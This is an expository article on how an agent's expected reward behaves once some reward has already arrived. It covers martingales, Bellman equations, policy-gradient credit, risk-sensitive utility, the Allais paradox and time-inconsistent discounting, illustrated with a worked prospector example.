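# Expected Reward Over Time: Past Rewards, Discounting and New Information

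## What is an agent's expected reward when part of it has already arrived?

An agent's expected reward is the average of the rewards it might receive, each weighted by its probability. A reward is a number that measures how good an event is for the agent, such as the money an investor makes or the score a programmer assigns to a learning program. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use expected reward to compare courses of action. In the textbook case, the agent compares them once, before anything has happened, but many decisions come up partway through. An investor might review a share that has paid dividends for years, or a student might consider leaving a degree half finished. By then, some of the reward is in the past and the agent usually knows more than it did at the start, and these two facts affect its expected reward in different ways.

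Suppose a prospector's claim is equally likely to be rich or poor. On day 1, a rich claim pays 6 and a poor claim pays 2. On day 2, she can stay for the same pay as the day before or leave for a job that pays a certain 3. Her best choice is to stay if the claim proves rich, earning 12 in total, and to leave if it proves poor, earning 5. Her expected reward before she starts is therefore 8.5. On the morning of day 2, her expected reward depends on whether she counts the pay she has already received. If she counts both days, it is now 12 or 5. If she counts only what is still to come, it is 6 or 3, so it has fallen even if the claim is rich.

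### Notation

The reward term $r_s$ is the reward that the agent receives at time $s$. The prospector has two reward terms, $r_1$ and $r_2$. At time $t$, her realised reward is the sum of the terms before $t$, and her remaining reward is the sum of the terms from $t$ onward. Her total reward is the sum of all the terms, each at full weight. She works out these amounts each morning before she receives that day's pay, so at $t=1$ she has realised nothing, at $t=2$ she has realised $r_1$, and at $t=3$ she has realised both terms.

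An agent can receive a reward without knowing it. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers usually assume that the agent observes each reward as it comes. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent can press a button to turn on reward monitoring, but monitoring incurs a penalty. The agent does best by walking to the goal with monitoring off, where it receives the reward without observing it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent observes no more rewards, but its task is unchanged because the supervisor, if present, would still give the same ones. So $r_s$ stands for the reward the agent has received, however much or little the agent knows about it.

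The agent's information, $I_t$, is everything it knows at time $t$. A policy is a rule for what the agent will do after each possible history. For example, "Stay if day 1 paid 6, otherwise leave" is a single policy, and a prospector who leaves a poor claim is still following it.

The conditional expectation $E[r_s \mid I_t]$ is the average of $r_s$ over the possibilities that $I_t$ leaves open, weighted by how probable each is given $I_t$. At the start, the prospector expects the first day's pay to be 4. A day later she has seen the pay, so her expectation equals the actual amount, 6 or 2. Expectations of later rewards also depend on the policy. At the start, she expects 4.5 from day 2 if she plans to leave only if the claim is poor, 4 if she plans to stay regardless, and 3 if she plans to leave regardless.

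Last comes the time weight $w(s,t)$, which is how much the agent, judging at time $t$, counts a unit of reward dated $s$. A weight of 1 is full weight and 0 is complete disregard. The agent's value at time $t$ is then

$$V_t = \sum_s w(s,t)\, E[r_s \mid I_t].$$

To calculate $V_t$, we take the expected value of each reward, past and future, given what is known now, multiply it by its weight, and add up the results. If every weight is 1, $V_t$ is the expected total reward. If past rewards have weight 0 and all others have weight 1, it is the expected remaining reward, which is what "value" ordinarily means in reinforcement learning without discounting. The prospector's two answers on the morning of day 2 therefore differ only in the past weight, which is the weight on rewards dated before the present.

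An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each point it may reach, it still ranks the available plans as it did earlier. The prospector is dynamically consistent. Before day 1 she prefers leaving a poor claim to staying on it, and she still does when she finds herself on one.

### Why the expected total moves only on news

The prospector's expected total starts at 8.5 and goes to 12 or 5 with equal chance. The average of 12 and 5 is 8.5. This is no accident of the numbers. Fix a policy, write $G$ for the total reward under it, and let $M_t = E[G \mid I_t]$ be the expected total at time $t$. Suppose that the agent forgets nothing, so that $I_{t+1}$ contains all of $I_t$. The law of iterated expectations, a basic rule of probability, then gives

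$$E[M_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[G \mid I_{t+1}] \,\big|\, I_t\big] = E[G \mid I_t] = M_t.$$

An agent should expect its estimate of total reward to be the same tomorrow, on average, as it is today. If the prospector knew that her estimate would rise overnight, she would already have reason to raise it. Probability theorists call a process with this property a martingale, and their standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The expected total can change a lot, but only when the agent learns something, and the possible changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

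This result depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent remembers what it has learned, since the estimates of an agent that loses information can drift back towards where they began. The second is that the average uses the agent's own probabilities. If only one claim in five in the district is in fact rich, the prospector's estimate will fall from 8.5 to an average of 6.4. An onlooker who knew the district could have predicted the fall, but the prospector could not.

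The expected remainder, $R_t$, behaves differently, since it loses each reward term as the agent receives it. Under a fixed policy,

$$R_t = E[r_t + R_{t+1} \mid I_t],$$

which is the Bellman equation, the basic equation of reinforcement learning. Rearranged, it shows that the remainder falls on average by exactly the pay that the agent expected for the period. The prospector's remainder goes from 8.5 to an average of 4.5, a fall of 4, and 4 is what she expected from day 1. In each particular case news comes on top. On a rich claim the remainder loses the 6 she has just pocketed and gains 3.5 from the discovery that the claim is rich, and ends at 6. On a poor claim it loses the 2 and a further 3.5, and ends at 3.

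Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, build a theory of value estimation on this relation. They prove that realised reward plus the expected remainder is a martingale under a fixed policy, and that in discrete time this is equivalent to the Bellman equation. They also prove a converse for continuous time, that an estimate of the remainder is the true expected remainder if it makes the sum a martingale from every starting point and is correct at the final date. The mathematics is straightforward, as they say, but they know of no earlier explicit statement of the condition in reinforcement learning.

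A program that learns to estimate values often works from the temporal-difference error: the reward just received, plus the new estimate of the remaining reward, minus the old one. This error is the change in the estimated total reward. The change should be zero on average, but Jia and Zhou show that choosing estimates to minimize its average square gives wrong answers in a random environment, because it penalizes estimates for changing even when new information justifies the change. In their simplest test, the task is to forecast where a randomly wandering point (a Brownian motion) will be at time 1. The correct forecast is always the point's current position, but the least-squares method produced a forecast that, early in the run, was minus half the current position.

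The same thing happens to the prospector. If we choose her three estimates (one for the start and one for each kind of claim after day 1) to minimise the sum of the two squared daily errors, the estimate for the start is correct at 8.5. But the estimated remainder is 4.25 after a rich day and 4.75 after a poor one, when the true values are 6 and 3, so the poor claim is ranked above the rich one. This happens because two small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change, so the method spreads the change from day 1 over both days. A correct expected total changes by 3.5 on day 1, when all the news arrives, and not at all on day 2. Jia and Zhou avoid this problem by comparing each estimate with the total that the agent finally obtains, and in their test this recovered the right forecast.

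An agent's expected total can also change when it learns about rewards it has already received. Suppose the mine's owner pays the prospector's earnings into a bank and she sees no statement until day 2 is over. She can no longer tell whether her claim is rich or poor, so she stays for an expected 4 rather than take the sure 3. Her expected total is 8 until she sees the statement. It then becomes 12 or 4, even though she has already received all of the reward.

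### The martingale optimality principle

The expected total is a martingale under any fixed policy, including a foolish one. A prospector who is resolved to stay come what may has an expected total of 8 at the start and 12 or 4 after day 1, which averages 8. So the martingale property of $M_t$ is no sign that the policy is good. To get a test of policies one has to change the process slightly, and add to the realised reward the *best achievable* remainder in place of the remainder under the policy that the agent is actually following:

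$$S_t = \text{realised reward} + \text{best achievable expected remainder}.$$

$S_t$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it kept what it has already received and acted optimally from now on. Under the martingale optimality principle of stochastic control, the mathematics of controlling random processes, $S_t$ stays level on average under an optimal policy and tends to fall under a worse one. The principle is usually worded as saying that $S_t$ is a supermartingale under every policy, meaning its expected next value is never above its present value, and a martingale under an optimal policy, meaning the two are equal.

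This is because the best achievable remainder at time $t$ is, by definition, the average total of this period's reward and the best achievable remainder afterwards when the agent takes the best available action. Any other action yields less on average, and $S_t$ falls on average by the difference. Here is $S_t$ under each of the prospector's four policies.

| Policy for day 2 | Start | After day 1 (rich / poor) | After day 2 (rich / poor) | Average at the end |
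|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay if rich, leave if poor | 8.5 | 12 / 5 | 12 / 5 | 8.5 |
| Always stay | 8.5 | 12 / 5 | 12 / 4 | 8 |
| Always leave | 8.5 | 12 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 7 |
| Leave if rich, stay if poor | 8.5 | 12 / 5 | 9 / 4 | 6.5 |

The policies are the same on day 1, when she has no choice to make. If she makes a mistake on day 2, $S_t$ falls at that moment, by 1 for staying on a poor claim or by 3 for leaving a rich one.

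In *The Martingale Optimality Principle*, Korn asks why anyone trying to maximise income would want a martingale, the model of a fair game, which leaves a player on average no richer than before. His answer is that someone whose position is already as good as it can be, like a football team at the top of the table, can do no better than stay level. His formal version concerns an agent who cares only about the final value of some process, which covers the prospector if the process includes the contents of her purse. Suppose that a policy's expected final value is a martingale when she follows that policy, and a supermartingale when she follows any other. Under a rival policy, that figure cannot rise on average, and on the last day it equals what the rival has actually earned. The rival therefore earns, on average, no more than the starting figure, which is what the original policy earns on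 average. From this Korn derives backward induction, which settles the last decision first and works back to the start, and is the natural way to solve the prospector's problem.

Some fields count costs instead of rewards, so the process tends to rise rather than fall. *Martingale approach to control for general jump processes* (2019) describes the process as the smallest expected total cost of following a given policy up to now and then switching to an optimal one. This total tends to rise the longer the agent follows an arbitrary policy before switching, but it does not rise on average if that policy is optimal. For rewards in continuous time, *Weak Functional Itô Calculus and Applications* (2014) states as well known that a policy is optimal if and only if the corresponding process is a martingale.

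If a policy is optimal, $S_t$ is a martingale, but the converse can fail when there is no last day. Suppose the prospector can collect a treasure worth 1 on any day she likes, forever, with no discount for delay. She loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, so $S_t$ stays at 1, but if she waits every day she gets nothing. The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) split optimality into two conditions. A policy is thrifty if it makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes", which is equivalent to $S_t$ being a martingale and to every action preserving the best achievable value. It is equalizing if the best achievable remainder, suitably discounted, shrinks to zero on average over time, so that the agent does not leave value permanently uncollected. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both. Waiting every day is thrifty but not equalizing. When there is a final day, as on the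 prospector's claim, nothing remains to collect after it, so every policy is equalizing and any policy that makes $S_t$ a martingale is optimal.

These terms come from gambling theory. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, credits the characterisation to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's book *How to Gamble If You Must* and reworks it within the standard axioms of probability, which the book had relaxed. Rieder (1976), in *On optimal policies and martingales in dynamic programming*, gave martingale conditions for optimal policies in very general multi-stage decision problems. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) proves the equivalence for a problem where all that matters is whether a process reaches its target before it dies out.

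### What a past weight below 1 does to the figure

So far we have assumed that a reward counts as much after it arrives as before. Suppose instead that the prospector gives past rewards a weight $w$ below 1 and still counts present and future rewards in full. At the start she has no past rewards, so $V_1$ is still 8.5. On the morning of day 2 her value is $6w + 6$ on a rich claim and $2w + 3$ on a poor one. The average is $4w + 4.5$, so her value drops by $4(1-w)$ on average. The drop is 2 when $w = 1/2$ and 4 when $w = 0$, in which case $V_t$ is just the expected remainder.

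She could have worked this out before she lifted a shovel. In general, with a constant past weight,

$$V_t - E[V_{t+1} \mid I_t] = (1-w)\,E[r_t \mid I_t],$$

because between one morning and the next only a single term changes its weight, the reward of the day, which goes from 1 to $w$. Day 2 shows the effect by itself. A prospector on a rich claim knows in the morning that she will earn 6, earns 6, and learns nothing. Her value nonetheless goes from $6w + 6$ to $12w$, a drop of $6(1-w)$.

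So $V_t$ can fall even when such an agent has learned nothing bad, or nothing at all. If $w$ is below 5/12, the prospector's value falls on day 1 even when the claim proves rich, which is the best possible outcome for her.

The value can remain a martingale when rewards have unequal weights, as long as each reward's weight stays fixed. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* discounts later rewards, but fixes each reward's weight by its date. If the prospector weights day 1's reward at 1 and day 2's at 0.9 on both mornings, her value starts at 8.05 and becomes 11.4 or 4.7, which average 8.05. The value stops being a martingale when a reward's weight changes as time passes, and this change can also push the value up. An agent that always discounts tomorrow's reward by a tenth relative to today's will value a sure 3 at 2.7 the day before and at 3 on the day, again without learning anything.

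### Acting, taking stock and judging the plan

People have at least three reasons for asking what an agent's expected reward is after part of it has arrived, and a figure that is useful for one purpose can be misleading for another.

The prospector needs only the remainder to decide what to do now. On a poor claim on the morning of day 2, she compares 2 for staying with 3 for leaving. If she includes her pay from day 1, she compares 4 with 5, and if she counts it at half weight, 3 with 4. Leaving is better by 1 whatever weight she gives the past, because her rewards add up and her pay from day 1 is the same whichever she chooses.

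If she wants to know how well things have gone, she can compare the expected total with what she originally expected. It is 3.5 higher if the claim is rich and 3.5 lower if it is poor. The expected remainder is less useful here because it falls from 8.5 to 6 on a rich claim, which looks like a setback. Realised reward alone is also not enough, because a first day that pays 6 is good partly for the 6 and partly for what it reveals about the second day.

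Or she may want to know whether she was right to take up the claim. Suppose she could have taken the job at a sure 3 on both days, for a total of 6. If the claim proves poor, she ends with 5 and will wish she had taken the job. But her plan should be judged by $I_1$, what she knew when she made it. On that information the claim was worth 8.5, so she was right to take it up, even if bad luck leaves her with 5.

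$S_t$ helps separate luck from judgement, because events can raise or lower it, but only the agent's own mistakes lower it on average. A prospector who stays on a poor claim finishes with 4, which is the 8.5 she expected at the start, minus 3.5 for bad luck and 1 for a bad decision. One who leaves a rich claim makes a worse decision but still finishes with more than she expected. Her total is 9, which is 8.5 plus 3.5 for good luck, minus 3 for the bad decision.

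## When can rewards already received be left out of a decision?

On the poor claim, leaving beat staying by 1 whatever weight the prospector gave to her first day's pay. To see why, let $V_t(a)$ be the agent's value at time $t$ if it follows option $a$ from now on, and split the sum at the present:

$$V_t(a) = \underbrace{\sum_{s<t} w(s,t)\,E[r_s \mid I_t, a]}_{\text{past part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{s\ge t} w(s,t)\,E[r_s \mid I_t, a]}_{\text{future part}}.$$

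Suppose the expected past rewards are the same whichever option the agent chooses, so that $E[r_s \mid I_t, a] = E[r_s \mid I_t]$ for every $s<t$. The past part is then a single number $P$ that appears in the value of every option. If $F(a)$ is the future part, then for any two options

$$V_t(a) - V_t(b) = \big(P + F(a)\big) - \big(P + F(b)\big) = F(a) - F(b).$$

Past rewards add the same amount to every option's total, so only future rewards affect how the agent ranks its options. This is true for any weights on past rewards, even if they differ by date, as long as they don't depend on the option.

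An agent doesn't need to know what rewards it has received to leave them out of a decision. If the prospector's pay goes into the bank without her seeing it, she expects 4 from day 1 whether she now stays or leaves. She therefore compares $4+4$ with $4+3$, and the 4 from day 1 doesn't affect her choice.

Her past pay can still matter as information, because she can use it to estimate what she will earn on day 2, which is in the future part of the sum. She can leave the past amount out when she adds up, but forgetting it would make her estimate worse. The advice to ignore sunk costs, meaning money already spent, has the same limit. A student deciding whether to finish a degree can ignore the fees she has paid, but not the marks she has earned, because her marks help to predict how the rest of the degree will go.

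Past events can also change the size of later rewards. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues study agents whose reward at a place shrinks by a fixed proportion with each visit, as a second ice cream rarely tastes as good as the first, in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*. They prove that no Bellman equation can link the values using only value and immediate reward, so the agent must also keep track of its visits. But the rewards from earlier visits still cancel when the agent compares its options, because those visits affect the decision only by changing future rewards.

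An agent's preferences have to meet some conditions before anyone can describe them with rewards that add up in this way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start with an agent that ranks gambles over histories and obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms of expected utility. They add one more axiom about placing an extra step $x$ in front of a history. In the undiscounted case, if two histories are equally likely, the agent must not care which of them gets the extra step. They prove that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when its utility has the form

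$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h),$$

where $x \cdot h$ is the step $x$ followed by the history $h$, $r(x)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(x)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. It follows that the gap in utility between two futures after the step is $\gamma(x)$ times the gap without it. A past step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but can't reverse their order. If $\gamma(x)=0$, as at the end of a game, all futures become equally good.

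### Past rewards in policy-gradient learning

The same cancellation occurs in policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning methods in which the program's policy gives each action a probability that depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$. The program tries to change the parameters in the direction that raises expected total reward, and it estimates this direction from experience. After each run, it takes every action $a_t$ that it chose after a history $h_t$, works out which change in the parameters would have made that action more likely, and multiplies this change by the total reward of the run:

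$$\nabla_\theta E[G] = E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \sum_s r_s\Big].$$

This gives an action credit for rewards that arrived before it. On average, the extra credit is zero. Given the history, past rewards have the same expectation whichever action the policy picks, so they only multiply the average of the gradient factor, which is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

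The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. A reward that is the same for every action therefore doesn't favour any of them.

Suppose a program is learning whether to stay or leave on the second day of a rich claim. It currently stays half the time, and its one parameter controls the odds so that the gradient factor is $+\tfrac12$ when it stays and $-\tfrac12$ when it leaves. Multiplying this factor by the total reward, 12 for staying or 9 for leaving, gives gradient estimates of 6 and $-4.5$, which average 0.75. Multiplying it by the remaining reward, 6 or 3, gives 3 and $-1.5$, which also average 0.75. But the standard deviation is 5.25 with the total reward and 2.25 with the remaining reward, so a program that counts day 1 needs more than five times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

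For this reason, programmers usually multiply each action's factor by the total reward from that action onward, called the reward-to-go. But past rewards don't always add noise. If the reward on day 1 had been −4.5, both estimates would be exactly 0.75, with no noise. Programmers deliberately reduce noise in a similar way by subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the action.

### When the past does not cancel

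Past rewards do not always cancel when options are compared. An agent's utility may be a curved function of its total reward, so that the value of another unit depends on how much it already has. If an agent is still learning which reward function is correct, its choice may change how past events are scored. A choice can also be evidence about rewards already received, in which case $E[r_s \mid I_t, a]$ differs between options even though no option can alter the past.

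Curved utility is the usual way to represent risk aversion. Suppose the prospector's utility is the square root of her total reward, and the mine shuts after day 1. On day 2, she can take a job that pays 3 for certain or join a venture that is equally likely to pay 0 or 7. The venture pays 3.5 on average, so she would always join it if she cared only about expected reward. With square-root utility, her choice depends on how much reward she has already received.

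| Already received | Utility of the sure 3 | Expected utility of the gamble | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.236 | 2.207 | 2.87 | Sure 3 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 3.028 | 3.17 | Gamble |
| 20 | 4.796 | 4.834 | 3.37 | Gamble |

For example, if she has already received 2, the job gives her $\sqrt{5}$ and the venture gives her $\sqrt{2}$ or $\sqrt{9}$ with equal chance. She prefers the venture only when her past reward exceeds 3.125, so she takes the job if her claim was poor and the venture if it was rich.

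A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that is as good as the gamble. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) relates it to the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, $-u''(x)/u'(x)$, which measures how sharply utility bends at a total of $x$. For square-root utility, the coefficient is $1/(2x)$, which falls as $x$ grows. The more the prospector has, the closer her utility is to a straight line over a gamble of fixed size, and the closer she is to valuing the gamble at its average of 3.5.

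We could call each rise in utility a "reward" and add these rewards up, but Bowling and colleagues note that a reward defined this way generally depends on the whole history. For example, a payment of 3 would be a reward of 0.82 to a prospector who already had 2, and of 0.32 to one who had 20.

An agent that doesn't know its past reward has to consider each possible amount and its probability, not just the expected amount. If the prospector knew she had received 4, she would gamble, since the gamble would be worth 2.658 to her and the job 2.646. But suppose her pay is in the bank and she hasn't seen the amount, which is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Her expected past reward is still 4, but the job is now worth 2.618 and the gamble 2.617, so she narrowly prefers the job.

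### Linear and exponential utility

We can work out which utility functions let a known past drop out of every decision. Suppose an agent has already received $x$ and is choosing among gambles over a further amount $y$. It ranks them by the expected value of $u(x+y)$. If the past is irrelevant, this ranking must match the one by the expected value of $u(y)$, for every $x$ and every gamble. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so

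$$u(x+y) = A(x) + B(x)\,u(y), \qquad B(x) > 0.$$

Assume that $u$ is smooth and increasing. Differentiating with respect to $y$ once and then again gives $u'(x+y) = B(x)u'(y)$ and $u''(x+y) = B(x)u''(y)$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes $B(x)$:

$$\frac{u''(x+y)}{u'(x+y)} = \frac{u''(y)}{u'(y)}.$$

This is true for every $x$, so the Arrow–Pratt coefficient $-u''/u'$ must be a constant $c$. If $c$ is zero, $u$ is a straight line. Otherwise $u'$ is proportional to $e^{-cy}$, and $u$ is exponential. For a risk-averse agent $c$ is positive, and we can write its utility as $-e^{-cy}$.

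Exponential utility lets us leave out past rewards because $e^{-c(x+y)} = e^{-cx}e^{-cy}$. Known past rewards multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so they don't change the order of the options. With $c=0.1$, the sure 3 has utility $-0.741$ and the gamble $-0.748$ for a prospector who has received nothing. If she has already received 20, the utilities are $-0.100$ and $-0.101$, so she takes the job in both cases.

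An unknown past can still matter to an agent with exponential utility. If the past and future amounts are independent, expected utility splits into a past factor and a future factor, and the past factor is again common to every option. But the same hidden fact often affects both amounts. The original claim, for example, is equally likely to pay 6 on both days or 2 on both days. The prospector has exponential utility with $c=0.3$, hasn't seen her day 1 pay, and can stay for another day or leave for a sure 3. If she considers only day 2, the expected utility of staying is $-0.357$ and that of leaving is $-0.407$, so she stays. If she includes the unseen pay from day 1, the expected utility of staying is $-0.164$ and that of leaving is $-0.145$, so she leaves.

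She leaves because a bad second day would follow a bad first day. The job pays 3 even if the claim is poor, so it protects her in the case where she has earned the least. She makes the same choice as someone who looks only at day 2 but puts the probability of a poor claim at 0.77 instead of 0.5. We get this figure by multiplying the probability of each kind of claim by $e^{-cx}$, where $x$ is what that kind of claim would already have paid, and rescaling so the results add to 1.

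In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2015) prove a general version of this for an agent trying to minimize its costs. With exponential utility, the agent can store probabilities for the hidden facts, adjusted to give more weight to possibilities in which its past costs would be higher. It then doesn't need a full record of what those costs might be.

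Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that an agent with exponential utility over its total discounted reward can disregard a known past, but has to keep track of the current discount factor, and so of the date. They give an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette. Every second period, the agent chooses between a bold gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance and a cautious one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each period halves the value of a reward. With utility $-e^{-x}$, the agent should take the cautious gamble the first time and the bold one every time after that, however its earlier gambles turned out. It should switch because from the second choice onward the rewards are at most a quarter of their original size, and over such small amounts its utility is almost linear.

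### Carrying the total forward

If the past does matter, the agent can treat the reward it has received so far as part of its present situation. Let $x$ be the ordinary state, such as where the agent is, and let $y$ be its total reward so far. Without discounting, the best achievable expected utility is then

$$W_t(x,y) = \max_a E\big[W_{t+1}(x',\, y+r_t) \mid x, a\big], \qquad W_{\text{end}}(x,y) = u(y),$$

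where $x'$ is the next state. The rewards only raise the running total $y$, and the agent applies its utility function once, at the end. This is again a Bellman equation, so backward induction works as before. For a discounted problem, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz present a method that Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder published in 2014, which adds the current discount factor as a third component. An optimal policy then needs only these three quantities, however long the history has been.

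The square-root prospector, whose mine shuts after day 1, shows what the extra component is worth. If she can see her total, she plans to gamble when it is 6 and take the job when it is 2, and her expected utility before day 1 is 2.632. If her plan for day 2 can't depend on the total, her best plan is always to take the job, which gives an expected utility of 2.618.

An agent that can't observe its total so far needs probabilities for what that total is. In the general problem that Bäuerle and Rieder solve, the agent needs joint probabilities for the hidden facts and its accumulated cost, since each is evidence about the other. In one of their examples, a person selling a house receives a series of offers from an unknown distribution. Each time the seller rejects an offer, they incur a waiting cost that they don't observe and that depends on the same unknown facts. Bäuerle and Rieder prove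 that the seller should accept any offer above a certain level, which depends on the seller's current probabilities for the unknown facts and the cost so far. If the costs don't depend on anything hidden, the agent needs only the usual probabilities for the hidden facts and a running total, which it knows.

Recent work in reinforcement learning applies this idea to a wider range of goals. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's "stock", and credit Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with introducing it in 2011 and David Kreps with outlining a similar quantity in 1977. Bäuerle and Ott wanted to maximise conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the stock follows the rule

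$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ converts past rewards into present units. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 9 from the latest step adds 10 to the stock. An earlier reward counts for more than an equal reward now because the agent discounts rewards more the further they are from the start.

The method estimates the full distribution of the remaining reward for each combination of state and stock, whereas an ordinary method would estimate only the average. Adding the stock to this distribution gives the distribution of the total, up to a scale factor, and the agent can pick the action whose distribution best suits its goal. Pires and colleagues show that this method can achieve some goals that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even when ordinary dynamic programming also has the stock. In their tests on the video game Pong, a single trained deep-learning agent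 could aim for different final scores when they changed its initial stock.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the method to other forms of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, where the weight on a reward falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. It shows that if the last day is known, the state, the stock and the date are enough to evaluate the agent's original goal from any later point. If there is no last day, it proves that for smooth utility functions, under certain conditions, the agent can follow its risk preferences up to some horizon and then maximise expected reward, with a limited loss. Jaquette's agent makes a similar switch when it moves permanently to the bold gamble.

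The result for a known last day assumes that an agent who prefers one distribution of totals to another in each of several cases still prefers it when chance decides which case arises. This is close to the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which requires that an agent who prefers $p$ to $q$ also prefer a chance of $p$ to the same chance of $q$ when everything else is equal. Some economists deny that a rational agent has to obey this axiom. An agent that doesn't obey it may need to know more about its past rewards than their total to make a decision.

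### Risks already borne

The economist Maurice Allais described a well-known pattern of choices that violates the axiom. Suppose a first draw has an 89% chance of ending the game. If it doesn't, the player chooses between a sure 1 million and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. A player stopped by the first draw receives 1 million in one version of the game and nothing in another. When asked to commit before the draw, many people choose the sure million in the first version, since this guarantees them 1 million whatever happens. In the second version they choose the gamble, since a 10% chance of 5 million looks better than an 11% chance of 1 million.

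Now suppose the first draw hasn't stopped her. In both versions, she has received nothing and has the same options. She can't tell from her realised reward or her stock which version she is in. The versions differ only in what she would have received if the draw had stopped her.

Peter Hammond uses "consequentialism" to mean that the best choice at a given point depends only on what can still happen, not on the rest of the decision tree. Gul and Lantto (1990) state his main result in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. If an agent is a consequentialist and its choices throughout a tree always agree with a single ranking of overall prospects, then (given continuity and a preference for better prizes) it must maximise expected utility. In the main step of the proof, an agent that prefers $p$ to $q$ in a direct choice must also choose $p$ when it can reach the same choice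 only by chance. It therefore prefers a chance of $p$ to the same chance of $q$, whatever happens otherwise, which is the independence axiom.

On this view, the Allais player who sees no difference between the two versions after the draw will have to abandon one of her plans. Critics argue from this that people who violate expected utility are dynamically inconsistent, and so open to exploitation.

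Machina (1989) replied in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that the charge is circular. People with such preferences don't evaluate each branch of a tree on its own, and consequentialism requires them to start doing so partway through. Gul and Lantto quote him as saying that, for such people, a risk that came to nothing is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant. Only the player in the first version has borne the risk of losing a near-certain million. If both players take this into account, the first chooses the sure million and the second chooses the gamble, as they planned, so neither is inconsistent.

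A consequentialist can reply that the description of an outcome should include anything that matters about the missed million. If a player would feel worse about ending with nothing after coming so close to a million, then that outcome is worse in the first version, and the options after the draw are no longer the same. If she wouldn't feel any worse, it is hard to see why a prize she didn't win should affect what she does now. Machina is right that Hammond's theorem doesn't prove his agents inconsistent, because they reject one of its premises. But the theorem does show that by rejecting it they must accept that two agents with the same preferences, rewards and prospects may have to choose differently because of something that never happened.

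This dispute is separate from the one about curved utility. A prospector with a square-root utility may choose differently after receiving 2 than after receiving 20, but she is still a consequentialist, because her final totals will differ. Machina's agents give weight to rewards they never received. $V_t$ has no term for such rewards, so no weight on past rewards can represent these agents' preferences.

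Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism. Suppose an agent's best overall prospect at the start is still available later, and every option it has later was also available as an overall prospect at the start. Then, they argue, that prospect should still be among its best choices. The agent can't be disappointed, since it can still get what it wanted, or elated, since it has no new options. This rule doesn't settle the Allais case, because the 5 million gamble was an overall prospect at the start only in combination with the 89% chance of stopping, not on its own.

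They prove that, for agents whose choices agree with a single well-behaved ranking, the weaker rule is equivalent to betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. The rule is also equivalent to being able to settle each later choice without regard to plans for events that didn't occur. In their example, a commuter finds two plans equally good: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If she follows the rule, driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must be as good as either plan.

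Gul and Lantto show that an agent of this kind chooses like an expected-utility maximiser within any one decision tree, although its utility function can change from one tree to another. It can therefore settle on a utility function at the start, when it considers all its prospects, and keep using it without thinking again about the prizes it didn't win.

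## When will an agent keep to its own plan as time passes?

An agent may abandon a plan even when everything has gone as it expected. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and knows exactly what she will want at every date. She chooses the schedule that is best by her present weights and begins to follow it. Strotz found that if she later reconsiders how best to use what is left, she will generally choose something other than the rest of her original schedule.

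An agent can abandon its own plan when the weight it gives a date depends on how far away the date is. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If the day matters to him because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches, but if he discounts it because it is months away, its weight will change. Suppose an agent gives a reward that is $n$ days away the weight $1/(1+n)$, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday it compares a reward of 7 on Tuesday with a reward of 12 on Wednesday. They are worth 3.5 and 4, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 7 and 6, so it takes the 7.

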